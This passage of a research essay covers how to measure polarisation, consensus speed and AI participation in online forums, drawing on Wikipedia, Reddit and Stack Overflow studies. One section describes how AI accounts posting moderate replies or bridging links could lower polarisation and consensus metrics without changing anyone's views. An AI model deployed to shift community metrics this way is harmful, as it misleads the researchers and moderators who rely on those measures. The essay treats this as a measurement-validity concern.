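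They correct the score by rewiring the network 500 times, finding the camps again in each version, and subtracting the average score from the real one. The corrected score is 0.30 for #leadersdebate and −0.06 for #translaw. To test the correction, they labelled each of the Finnish networks as polarised or not after reading samples of tweets, and used existing labels for the other 20 networks. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the original measures scored between 0.20 and 0.53 at matching the labels. The correction improved every measure, by 38 to 220 per cent, and the worst corrected measure beat the best uncorrected one. Two of the simplest measures, which only compare links within and between the camps, were among the best.

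The labels are only a second measure of polarisation. Salloum and colleagues looked for signs such as "us-versus-them" language and opposite opinions, and by default they counted any network with a hashtag containing "election" as polarised. Agreement with these labels supports construct validity, but it is not evidence about whether polarised groups reason worse.

In a later comparison in *DSP*, Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025) generated random networks of 10,000 members and assigned the members to two camps at random, instead of letting software search for a good division. Modularity was then zero, as it should be, but random-walk controversy was still about 0.08, partly because some walks start at an influencer and so end immediately on the side where they began. The search for a good division is therefore a source of the noise in modularity, and much of the problem disappears if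 a researcher can identify the camps independently, for example from members' stated positions.

Preti and colleagues also object to the correction. They applied it to artificial networks where the right answer is obvious, such as a ring in which everyone is linked only to two members of the opposite camp. The correction often moved scores away from the right answer, and turned some negative scores positive. Their own measure, DSP, drops the influencers and treats every member as a possible source of information. It averages how much members hear from their own camp rather than the other, and is designed to have an expected value of zero on random networks. On the Finnish networks, it distinguished polarised from unpolarised cases about as well as random-walk controversy did.

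The safest option for a forum is to publish the raw score alongside the average for rewired versions of its network, which Salloum and colleagues suggest as an alternative to subtracting one from the other. This is easier now that *netseg* (Bal and Bojanowski, 2026) provides tested software for most of these measures and lets researchers choose which random networks to compare. Bal and Bojanowski also counted roughly 8,000 works on networks and polarisation since 2010, of which fewer than 2 per cent had a code repository linked in their records.

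### Hostility between camps

A simple measure of affective polarisation is the difference in tone between replies to opponents and replies to allies. *Affective Polarization and Dynamics of Information Spread in Online Networks* (2023) used this method on Twitter discussions of COVID-19 and of the US Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Software estimated the emotions in each reply. Anger, disgust and toxicity were substantially higher in replies to opponents, but love, sadness and optimism did not differ significantly. Replies to opponents were also shorter, by an average of 17 characters in the abortion data and 8 in the COVID-19 data, which does not suggest that people gave their opponents more reasons.

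Comparing anger in replies between camps with anger in replies within them is better than tracking overall anger, because a year of bad news that makes everyone angrier should leave the difference roughly unchanged. But the comparison misses contempt that people express politely, and it can't be made once the camps stop replying to each other.

Nettasinghe, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *In-Group Love, Out-Group Hate*, avoid measuring tone and infer hostility from how people change their minds. Take someone who opposes masks, and let $p$ be the probability that this person supports them in the next period. The model is

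$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha\,\Delta_{\text{in}} - \beta\,\Delta_{\text{out}} - \delta$$

$\Delta_{\text{in}}$ is the number of mask supporters minus the number of mask opponents among the person's contacts in their own camp, divided by the person's total number of contacts. $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ is the same for contacts in the other camp, and $\delta$ is reluctance to change. A positive $\beta$ means that people move away from whatever the other camp favours, which Nettasinghe and colleagues call out-group hate.

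They fitted the model to American tweets from 2020, using software to classify 11.4 million about masks and 8.3 million about lockdowns. For all users, $\beta$ was 0.25 on masks and 0.75 on lockdowns. For "partisans", who often retweeted politicians and pundits, it was 0.63 and 1.05. The pull of a person's own camp was far stronger, with $\alpha$ between 3.75 and 5.11. For example, a partisan's own camp might be evenly split on lockdowns, while opponents make up half of the partisan's contacts. If the opponents all support lockdowns, the odds that the partisan comes to support them are about 41 per cent lower than if the opponents were evenly split too. In the same situation, the odds that an ordinary user comes to support masks are 12 per cent lower.

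A positive $\beta$ does not necessarily show that the two camps hate each other. The estimates assume that every user sees everyone else's stance, and $\beta$ would also be positive if party leaders or news channels pulled the camps apart while neither camp paid attention to the other.

### Do divided groups reason worse?

The best-known evidence that polarisation is not a sign of damaged reasoning comes from Wikipedia. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) studied about 224,000 English articles on politics, social issues and science. They placed each editor on a scale from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) according to how much text the editor had added to articles about American liberalism and American conservatism. They measured an article's polarisation as the variance of its editors' positions. Software built by Wikimedia researchers graded the articles'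 quality on six levels, from "stub" to "featured article".

More polarised teams produced better articles. After the researchers controlled for the article's length, the number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience, one extra unit of polarisation, measured as variance, multiplied the odds of a higher grade by 18.57 for politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. One unit is a very large difference, equal to that between a team in complete agreement and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of that size would multiply the odds by about 1.12 for politics and 1.03 for the other two subjects.

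Talk pages suggest how the benefit might arise. Polarised teams argued there at greater length and cited Wikipedia's policies more often, yet had fewer toxic flare-ups. The most polarised third of teams covered a 5.6 per cent narrower range of subjects than the least polarised third, and used a 23.4 per cent more varied vocabulary. Kharazian and colleagues offer some support for this explanation. They found that ideological division among editors was one of the Serbian Wikipedia's strengths, and they connect this with the results of Shi and colleagues.

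The study has weaknesses. Good articles may attract editors from both sides, rather than the mix of editors making them good. The software graded an article's content without checking whether its claims were true. The measure of political position is also rough. Among the 28 survey respondents in the comparison, its correlation with party identification was only 0.35.

Members of these teams held different positions, but they were working on the same article, so interactional polarisation within the team was low, and there is little sign of hostility on the talk pages. The study is evidence that disagreement can help when the two sides have to produce a common text, which most forums don't require.

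Becker and colleagues (2019) tested the opposite arrangement, using groups from only one side. People answered factual questions on which the parties tend to differ, saw estimates from others in their own party, and answered again. The answers became more accurate and the parties' beliefs moved closer together, as George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports. Becker cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group whose members want to stir up controversy might behave differently. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the benefit of such exchanges depends both on people's first estimates and on how far influence is concentrated in a few members, so the same network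 can help or hurt accuracy depending on the question.

The best argument that polarisation does harm is that it affects which sources people trust. People often judge a source by whether its statements fit what they already believe, which is sensible when they know little else about it. Suppose Ana is 80 per cent sure that the filter works and Carla is 80 per cent sure that it doesn't. A stranger posts that it doesn't. Both think the stranger is equally likely to be a good source, who is right 90 per cent of the time, or to be guessing. By Bayes' rule, Ana's estimate that the stranger is a good source falls from 50 to 34 per cent, while Carla's rises to 60. The next time the stranger posts, Ana will give the post less weight than Carla does, even if it contains the laboratory test that would settle the question.

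*Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024) simulated communities of agents who cared only about accuracy. Judging sources in this way produced polarisation, and so did the social network. Each made the other's effects worse, and the problem grew with the size of the network. Although these are simulations, they counter part of the argument from Becker's experiments by showing that wanting to be accurate does not always prevent camps from forming.

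The split over masks during the pandemic is a real example of camps dividing over a question with a large factual component. Nettasinghe and colleagues found that American liberals and conservatives on Twitter supported masks at similar rates until 3 April 2020, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended them. Conservative support then fell sharply. Whichever camp was closer to the truth, people were dividing by party on a question where party should have been irrelevant.

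Affective polarisation seems the most worrying of the three, since it gives people a reason to reject a correction because of who offers it. Interactional polarisation is a concern if it prevents corrections from reaching the people who need them. Positional polarisation alone is weak evidence of damage, and in a community like Wikipedia it may even be a good sign.

### How AI could lower the scores

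Measured polarisation can fall in a way that is easy to mistake for an improvement. Suppose 50 AI accounts join the forum in which 50 members say the filter removes 15 per cent of the lead and 50 say 75 per cent. The accounts post, in a reasonable tone, that the truth is probably around 45 per cent. The Esteban–Ray index falls from 0.150 to 0.089, although no human member has changed their estimate and nobody has tested the filter.

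Network measures are just as easy to shift. *Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016) studies which new links between users would lower a network's random-walk controversy the most. The aim was to recommend contacts to real people, but accounts that reply to both sides would also add links. Suppose that 10 AI accounts, five assigned to each camp, join the forum with a modularity of 0.30, and each exchanges replies with 10 people from each camp. That adds 200 links, half of them between camps, and modularity falls to 0.20.

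A human-only series would stay at 0.150 and 0.30 in these two cases. It would be less useful for measuring hostility, because members can ask a chatbot to make their own posts more polite. Human accounts would then post less angry replies to opponents, but the members might dislike and distrust each other as much as before. If their posts share the same bland phrasing, software that looks for positions could also miss a disagreement.

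Some bridging posts may help, as the bot that suggested missing arguments did in the experiments by Vuk and colleagues. But more contact with opponents doesn't always bring people together. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions*, a later paper on the same kind of model as Nettasinghe and colleagues used, considers two parties of about equal size that would reach a consensus if everyone saw a fair sample of the population. The model can produce division if people instead see their opponents' choices more often than their own side's. So an AI account that keeps showing each camp the other's views could improve the network score while making the camps more hostile.

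To find out whether a fall in polarisation is genuine, a researcher could track what happens after one camp corrects the other. When a believer in the filter posts a false claim and a sceptic links to a test that refutes it, the believer or others in the same camp may stop repeating the claim. If this happens after a growing share of corrections, and the number of friendly replies between camps also rises, the camps are probably learning from each other. If replies become friendlier while the false claims continue as before, the community has become more pleasant to read but no better at correcting its errors.

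## Is fast agreement a warning sign?

A forum whose camps have stopped arguing will probably also settle questions sooner. Consensus speed is the time between someone opening a question and members reaching a stable agreement on it. If that time falls from a week to a day, members may now have better evidence, or several AI accounts may have endorsed the first answer before anyone checked it.

### Measuring the time to agreement

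Wikipedia's "requests for comment" are useful for measuring how quickly editors reach consensus because each has a start date and often an end date. Editors who can't settle a dispute on a discussion page post a question there and mark it with a template. A bot then adds the question to public lists and notifies some of the editors who have volunteered to comment. When the discussion is over, an uninvolved editor may "close" it with a statement that summarizes the arguments and declares the outcome. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) describes a study of 7,316 such requests on the English Wikipedia from 2011 to 2017. Jane Im led the study and published it with Zhang and others in 2018.

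The starting point affects the result. Editors open a request only after an ordinary discussion has failed, so timing from the request leaves out the earlier argument and includes any time when nobody is discussing the question. The first comment took 16.47 days on average, but the median was 3.91 days. A few requests that went unanswered for a very long time raised the average, so the median is the better summary for a yearly series.

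The closing statement is a convenient end point, but it can come long after the agreement. Formally closed requests took 45.56 days on average, including 16.74 days after the last comment spent waiting for someone to write the statement. If closers began using chatbots to summarise long discussions, most of that wait could disappear, and the average would drop towards 29 days even though nobody had agreed any sooner. It is therefore better to measure up to the last comment before closure.

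Most forums have no closers, so a researcher needs a rule, such as treating a question as settled once 80 per cent of the members who have taken a position agree. This is cruder than the judgement of Wikipedia's closers, several of whom told Im's team that they give less weight to votes without reasons. A counting rule is also sensitive to AI participation. If eight of 12 human members favour an answer, the question is still open in a human-only series, at 67 per cent, but counting 10 AI accounts on the same side would raise the share to 82 per cent and settle it.

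Deadlines also affect how quickly a community seems to agree. *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction* (2023) reports that on Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, editors have seven days to discuss deleting a property (a type of fact the database records) and 30 days for a request for comment. Halving these limits would make discussions look faster, regardless of what the editors thought.

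A stable agreement also has to last for some minimum period, such as 30 days. Stack Overflow once ran a 30-day test that cut the number of votes needed to close a question to new answers, or to reopen it, from five to three. During the test it tracked "close wars", in which users close a question, reopen it and close it again. Without a minimum period, each of those closures would count as a quick agreement.

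### Questions that nobody settles

Of the 7,087 requests that the researchers in Im's study could classify, uninvolved editors formally closed 57.65 per cent, somebody ended 9.48 per cent informally, and 32.86 per cent went stale without being settled. Leaving out the unsettled questions would make a community seem to settle questions faster than it does, just as leaving out uncorrected errors distorts correction time. Newly opened questions are also hard to account for, because nobody can know yet how long they will take.

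Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can handle such incomplete records. Zancanaro and Piccardi (2014) applied it to question-and-answer communities on Stack Exchange. The usual estimate of the share of questions still open after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where $d_i$ is the number of questions settled on day $t_i$ and $n_i$ is the number that were still open and under observation just before.

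Suppose a forum has 10 recent questions. Members settle three of them on day 2, which leaves 70 per cent open. Two others are only three days old when the researcher collects the data, so they drop out of the calculation after day 3. Of the remaining five, members settle two on day 6. The share still open is then $0.7 \times 3/5$, or 42 per cent, so the median time to agreement is six days. The median for the five settled questions alone would be two days.

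The method assumes that the questions that drop out would have been settled at about the same pace as the rest. That is reasonable for merely recent questions, but not for abandoned ones. Closers told Im's team that they avoid requests that are too complicated or too bitter, and one recalled thinking that a request "needs one of Wikipedia's big names to close". Other requests go stale because everybody already agrees and nobody bothers to say so. A forum should therefore publish the share of abandoned questions alongside the median. Im (2018) made the Wikipedia data public in *rfc.sql*, so other researchers can try different definitions on the same requests.

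### Why well-connected groups can settle too soon

The philosopher Kevin Zollman published the best-known argument against fast agreement in 2007. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with a group of doctors. The doctors all know that an old drug works half the time. A new drug works slightly more or slightly less often, and each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that it is better. In every round, each doctor treats 1,000 patients with the drug that seems better to that doctor. The doctors then look at their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

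If the new drug's success rate is either $0.5 + \epsilon$ or $0.5 - \epsilon$, and it works for $k$ of $n$ patients, the odds that it is the better drug change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\epsilon}{0.5-\epsilon}\right)^{2k-n}$$

Zollman made the new drug only slightly better than the old one, with a success rate of 50.1 per cent ($\epsilon = 0.001$). About one batch in 10 will have 480 successes or fewer. A batch with exactly 480 multiplies the odds that the new drug is better by 0.85, so a doctor who was 53 per cent sure of this becomes 49 per cent sure and goes back to the old drug.

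That doctor now produces no more evidence about the new drug. If every doctor gives it up, the evidence stops and the mistake becomes permanent. When all the doctors are linked, they see the same results, so a run of bad luck can discourage all of them together. In a ring, where each doctor sees only two colleagues' results, some are likely to miss the bad results and keep using the new drug. Zollman found that groups with fewer links took longer to agree but were more likely to choose the better drug.

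The benefit comes from what Zollman calls *transient diversity*, disagreement that lasts long enough for the group to test both options properly and then ends. Strong initial beliefs can also provide it, because stubborn doctors don't give up after one bad batch. But when Zollman combined very strong beliefs with few links, more groups failed to agree within 10,000 rounds.

Research on stomach ulcers shows the danger of ending a disagreement early. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The study had used a stain that shows the bacterium that causes ulcers poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea about 25 years later and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

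Rosenstock and colleagues reran Zollman's model with many other settings, at least 10,000 times each, and found that the advantage of having fewer links often disappears. With 10 doctors, the advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and zero from 52.5 per cent upwards. It also shrank as groups grew. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original success rates, fully linked groups chose the better drug in 99.12 per cent of runs, and rings did so in every run. But the rings took 1,977 rounds on average instead of 20, a delay few communities would accept for that improvement.

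In this model, fast agreement is a serious risk only when the question is hard, whether because the options are almost equally good, the group is small, or each batch of evidence is small. A programming forum that agrees within an hour on how to stop a crash is probably fine, since members can try the fix. A health forum that agrees as quickly that a supplement slightly lowers the risk of a disease deserves more suspicion. A single median for both kinds of question would hide this difference. Rosenstock and colleagues also suggest remedies that don't require people to ignore each other's data, such as requiring a minimum amount of evidence before the group decides.

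Forum members often see other people's verdicts without the evidence behind them, which can lead them to agree on the wrong answer. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, illustrates this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People draw three marbles each in private and announce in turn which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three say red, and the fourth person draws two blue marbles and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out the fourth person's evidence, and the other announcements together make red more likely. The fourth person therefore says red, and so does everyone after. The group can agree on red even if all the draws together point to blue.

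Economists call it an *information cascade* when people follow earlier opinions instead of their own evidence, and Zollman reports that groups in laboratory experiments largely behave as the theory predicts. In a forum, 20 quick agreements may therefore reflect the evidence of only two or three people. AI accounts that reply first could start a cascade without outnumbering the human members.

### When everybody consults the same AI

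In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated a community of 100 research teams with access to one AI system. Each team's approach consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to use a particular animal model or method of analysis. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a choice that works for one team may fail for another.

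The teams start with random approaches. In each round, a team has a 10 per cent chance of looking at its most successful neighbour in the network and copying that neighbour's whole approach if it is better. Otherwise, the team either tries changing one decision within its own expertise or asks the AI. The AI covers 10 of the 20 decisions and recommends the current most successful team's choices to everyone. Teams accept the advice only if it improves their results.

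To measure diversity before convergence, Fazelpour and colleagues count the decisions on which each pair of teams differs and average this over all pairs. They then plot that average over time and take the area under the curve, which is roughly the sum over all rounds. For example, if the average difference in successive rounds is 10, 6, 3 and 0, the sum is 19. If the teams converge faster, with averages of 10, 3, 1 and 0, it is 14. A researcher studying a forum could similarly add up the effective number of viewpoints for each day that a question stays open. This would distinguish a week of real disagreement from one in which everyone repeats the first answer.

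The AI reduced diversity by 25 per cent on average, but whether it did harm depended on the problem. Final results improved if at least 80 per cent of the dependencies were between decisions in the same half, either the AI's half or the other, especially when the teams used the AI in moderation. If the share was 70 per cent or less, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made results worse. Diversity fell most on the separable problems, where the AI helped most, so the size of the fall was a poor guide to the harm.

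Early results were also misleading. In the first tenth of the rounds, communities with the AI were well ahead of those without it. They kept a small advantage to the end when each team had expertise in only five decisions, but often finished behind when each had expertise in 15, because those teams could have found better approaches themselves if they had searched for longer.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. An AI that recommended the choices of a random team from the top tenth helped only when the problem was easy to divide. An AI that suggested the single change most useful to the team asking helped much more widely, and at low rates of use it preserved or slightly increased diversity. But this second system had complete information about each team's approach and the effect of every change, which no chatbot has. The simulated teams also recognise bad advice immediately and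 lose only a round, whereas a forum member who accepts bad advice about a water filter may not find out for years.

Limiting contact, as in Zollman's ring, may not protect a community made up largely of AI accounts. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents using eight language models and found that the network's connectivity did not explain the outcome. With four of the models, the populations confidently adopted false claims. Perhaps the agents are too similar for separation to matter. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026) points out that human members are roughly independent, whereas anyone can copy a few near-identical agents across a network.

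### When convergence improves accuracy

Experiments show that agreement can grow without any gain in accuracy. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested 144 people and found that even mild social influence could make a group's estimates less useful. They describe three effects, which this example illustrates. Suppose a filter really removes 35 per cent of the lead, and five members estimate 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent. After seeing each other's answers, they revise their own to 45, 48, 50, 52 and 55.

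The average is 50 both times, so the group has lost diversity without reducing its error. The true value was well inside the range of estimates and is now outside it, so an outsider who relied on that range would be misled. The members are also likely to feel more confident, because the others now give almost the same estimate. Lorenz and colleagues found that confidence rose in this way even though accuracy had not improved.

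Convergence can also improve accuracy, depending partly on who has the most influence. Zollman reports that in a 2017 experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola, group estimates moved towards the first guesses of the people with the most connections. This helps if those people know more than the rest, but hurts if they are merely popular.

The reanalysis by Almaatouq and colleagues adds that influential members can help even if they know no more than anyone else. Let $\omega$ be the extra weight that the group gives to one member, whose first estimate is $a_1$, and let $\bar{a}$ be the average of all first estimates. The group's final estimate is

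$$\omega a_1 + (1-\omega)\,\bar{a}$$

Suppose 10 members guess how many litres a filter cartridge can clean, and the answer is 120. Nine say 100 and one says 10,000, so the average is 1,090. If one of the nine gets a third of the total weight on top of an equal share of the rest, the group's estimate falls to 760, which is still far too high but much closer to the answer. When first estimates are spread evenly around the truth, giving one person extra weight mostly adds that person's error. Most of the tasks in the four reanalysed experiments had the lopsided pattern, with many low estimates and a few very high ones.

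*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In that model, whether influence helps depends on how diverse and accurate the group is at the start. Two forums could therefore converge equally fast even if only one of them is moving towards the truth.

### Speed and reversals

Consensus speed is more informative if a community also tracks what happens to its decisions afterwards. Suppose a forum settles 200 questions a year and its median time to agreement falls from six days to two. A researcher could then count how many of those questions members reopen within 90 days.

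| | Median time to agreement | Questions reopened | Share reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 6 days | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| This year, first possibility | 2 days | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| This year, second possibility | 2 days | 30 of 200 | 15% |

In the first case, the forum may have just become quicker. In the second, it is probably closing questions too soon. With 200 questions a year, the difference between 5 and 15 per cent is unlikely to be chance, but with only 40 it would mean six reopened questions instead of two, which could easily be chance. The 90-day limit is necessary because people have had more time to challenge older decisions. The loss of easy questions to chatbots can't explain the faster agreement, because it would make agreement slower.

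*Reversal rate* should mean the share of decisions whose outcome changes, since reopening a question does not always reverse the decision. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. Zhang mentions a list, kept mainly by two editors, of 80 requests for comment whose closures other editors reviewed. The reviews upheld 40 per cent of the closures and changed 25 per cent, or 20 closures. Those 20 are only about half a per cent of the 4,086 formal closures in the dataset. The true rate may be higher, because the list may be incomplete and editors can also overturn a decision by starting a new request.

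The Go programming language has more complete records. *An empirical study on declined proposals* (2025) found that proposed changes to the language took a median of 31 days to decline and 37 to accept. People resubmitted 14.7 per cent of the declined proposals, and 19 of the 75 resubmissions led to acceptance, so roughly 4 per cent of declined proposals were eventually accepted. If the median time to decline a proposal fell to 10 days and the share later accepted rose to 12 per cent, Go's developers would have good reason to think they were declining proposals too hastily.

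Some reversals are healthy. If a new laboratory test shows that the filter doesn't work, the forum's members ought to change their minds. A researcher could read a sample of the reversals and separate those that followed new evidence from those based on arguments or sources already available when the question closed. Only the second kind suggests haste. Even then, a community may reasonably prefer quick decisions if mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, as with the wording of a Wikipedia article on a minor footballer.

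Speed alone is therefore a poor warning sign. Faster agreement with more reversals of the second kind is a much better one, provided members can still challenge decisions. On the Croatian Wikipedia, the blocked critics could not reopen disputes, so fast decisions and a reversal rate near zero would have looked excellent.

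## Can a change in a community be traced to AI?

If a forum's members start settling questions faster but reversing more of their decisions, the cause may be AI accounts, new moderators, a site redesign or a year of confusing news. To attribute the change to AI participation, a researcher has to show that AI participation grew and that the change would not have happened without it.

### What detectors find and miss

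AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Some are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. Others rely on the fact that language models tend to pick words that another language model would expect. Fast-DetectGPT, a free detector of this second kind, runs a text through a small language model, which gives a probability for every word that could come next. It then computes

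$$d = \frac{\log p(x) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\log p(x)$ measures how probable the small model finds the actual words, $\mu$ is the average it would expect if it had picked the words itself, and $\sigma$ is the typical spread around that average. If $\log p(x)$ is −280, $\mu$ is −320 and $\sigma$ is 20, the text scores 2. People choose surprising words more often, so their texts usually score lower.

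La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran this detector on comments posted in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They collected about 38 million comments and kept the 9 million with at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), because detectors do badly on short texts. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave a probability of 99 per cent or more. The table shows the highest monthly share in each of their five categories of subreddit.

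| Category | Subreddit with the highest peak | Share flagged | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | r/teenagers | 8.5% | February 2023 |
| Social support | r/malefashionadvice | 7.7% | July 2023 |
| Information seeking | r/askscience | 6.3% | July 2023 |
| Chit-chat | r/funny | 3.1% | May 2023 |
| Discussion | r/politics | 1.3% | September 2023 |

About 2 per cent of active users posted all the flagged comments. Lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 per cent doubled the estimated share, so the differences between subreddits are more informative than the levels. However, r/teenagers is a doubtful case, because the detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues found these comments repetitive and lacking in punctuation, and suggested that people had used older text generators. It seems at least as likely that teenagers wrote them, since repeated phrases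 are easy for a language model to predict and the detector could therefore flag them by mistake.

The study excludes three-quarters of the comments because they were too short, so it misses people who use a chatbot for a quick reply and AI accounts that post one-line agreement.

Detectors also give different results for text that a person and a model wrote together. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested two detectors on 258 essays and scientific texts of this kind. One flagged 94 per cent and the other 34 per cent. A forum member who has a chatbot tidy up a post could therefore count as an AI user in one study and not in another.

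A bigger problem is that detectors are worse at recognising text from newer models. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, had four language models reply to real Reddit posts and mixed the replies with comments by people. Given one AI comment and one human comment, Fast-DetectGPT scored the AI comment higher 79 per cent of the time if it came from GPT-4o, released in 2024. For the other three models the figure was between 55 and 66 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Binoculars, a detector that uses two language models instead of one, reached 94 per cent for GPT-4o but only 70 per cent for GLM-5.2, the one model released in 2026. La Cava and colleagues found that AI use levelled off after the first surge in 2023. The comments they studied were long and so easier to classify, but part of that levelling off could still come from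 their detector missing text from newer models.

The most careful estimate for 2026 covers the whole web. Visokay and colleagues sampled more than five million pages from an archive that regularly scans the public web, and estimate that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a comparable 2026 figure for online communities, and the web figure is a poor substitute because the share varied by type of site, from about 6 per cent on American government and university sites to almost 30 per cent on .com sites.

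### From flagged posts to the true share

The share of posts that a detector flags is not the share that AI wrote. Let $t$ be the true share, $s$ the detector's sensitivity (the share of AI posts it flags) and $f$ its false positive rate (the share of human posts it flags). The flagged posts consist of AI posts it caught and human posts it got wrong:

$$\text{flagged} = s\,t + f\,(1-t), \qquad t = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

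Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 70 per cent flags 6 per cent of a forum's posts. If its false positive rate is 3 per cent, the true share of AI posts is 4.5 per cent. If the false positive rate is 5 per cent, the true share is 1.5 per cent, and at 6 per cent there may be no AI posts. The sensitivity matters less here. With a false positive rate of 3 per cent, the estimated share is 6.4 per cent if the sensitivity is 50 per cent and 3.4 per cent if it is 90 per cent.

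An AI-text detector can wrongly flag far more human writing on real web pages than in its published tests, so a researcher can't rely on the published false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1 per cent of the human texts in a standard test collection. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when AI text was so rare that they could treat every flag as a mistake. The detector flagged 4.5 per cent of the English pages and 28.5 per cent of the pages that mixed English with another language. To check that the old pages were written by people, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of them, and it flagged two.

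Any forum that existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 has old posts that can serve the same purpose. For r/teenagers, this would mean treating the share of posts flagged in early 2022 as the false positive rate. The method assumes that people still write as they did then. If members have picked up chatbots' phrases, or if the forum has gained many members who write in a second language, the old rate will be too low.

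Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because nobody has a reliable collection of the AI posts in a given forum. Researchers use test collections instead, which can make a detector look more sensitive than it is. Some of Visokay and colleagues' test texts came from the same collection as their detector's training data. When they excluded those texts, the detector's sensitivity to fully AI-written English text fell from 90 to 73 per cent.

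In a yearly series, a detector's sensitivity also changes as people switch to new models. Suppose AI writes 10 per cent of a forum's posts every year, and the false positive rate stays at 3 per cent. If sensitivity falls from 70 to 40 per cent, the flagged share drops from 9.7 to 6.7 per cent. A researcher who still assumes 70 per cent would conclude that AI's share had fallen to 5.5 per cent. Researchers therefore need to retest the detector each year on text from the models people currently use.

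The correction works for totals but can't show which posts AI wrote. In the forum where the true share is 4.5 per cent, people wrote almost half of the flagged posts. A human-only series that dropped every flagged post would lose some human posts and keep 30 per cent of the AI ones. It is safer to judge an account by many of its posts, and to publish the series at two or three thresholds to show how much the result depends on the threshold.

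### Whose writing gets flagged

False positives would do less harm to a human-only series if they fell on members at random. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) tested this on about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from subreddits for autistic people and the rest from popular subreddits with similar personal stories. A detector flagged 1.9 per cent of the posts from the autistic subreddits and 1.5 per cent of the others. Detectors are less accurate on short texts, and the posts from the autistic subreddits were shorter, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7 against 1.2 per cent.

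The difference is small, and the evidence for it is limited. The detector dates from 2019 and was built to recognise GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's. Chambers and Kelley inferred who was autistic from the subreddit, and some of the newer posts may really have been AI-written. But they cite an earlier study in which several detectors were more likely to flag text by non-native English speakers. If a health forum removed flagged posts from its human-only series, it could lose a disproportionate number of immigrants' posts, and the detector might then lower measured viewpoint diversity.

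Human suspicion that content is AI-generated is no better as a measure. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, studied r/RealOrAI, a subreddit whose members judge whether pictures, videos and recordings are real. In 285 posts where the submitter knew the answer and later revealed it, the community's overall verdict was right 72 per cent of the time. The community labelled 55 of the 166 real items as AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI items.

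Over the year, the odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16 per cent a month. The community also seemed to get better at recognising AI items, at about the same rate, so overall accuracy barely changed. Members had apparently become more likely to answer "AI" whatever they were looking at. Text may be different, but a rise in complaints about AI posts in a forum could also reflect growing suspicion rather than more AI. A group that mistakes a third of real items for AI would report many AI posts even if the forum had none.

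### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow appears to be the clearest case of a community that AI has damaged, though by drawing people away rather than by posting. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
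| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count for December 2024 is well below the 25,566 that Pang and colleagues reported. The database omits deleted questions, which probably explains much of the gap. KIberblick notes that the figure for July 2026 dropped from 1,442 to 1,175 between two queries. A researcher who wants a consistent series should therefore count each month's questions after the same delay.

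The simplest way to look for an effect of ChatGPT is an *interrupted time series*, which extends the trend from before an event and compares it with what happened afterwards. The usual equation is

$$y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - T) D_t + \epsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the number of questions in month $t$, the event happens in month $T$, and $D_t$ is 0 before it and 1 from then on. A sudden jump shows up in $\beta_2$ and a change of slope in $\beta_3$. Stack Overflow had already lost almost half of its questions by November 2022, at an average of about 7 per cent a year. Had that pace continued, the site would have received roughly 82,000 questions in September 2026.

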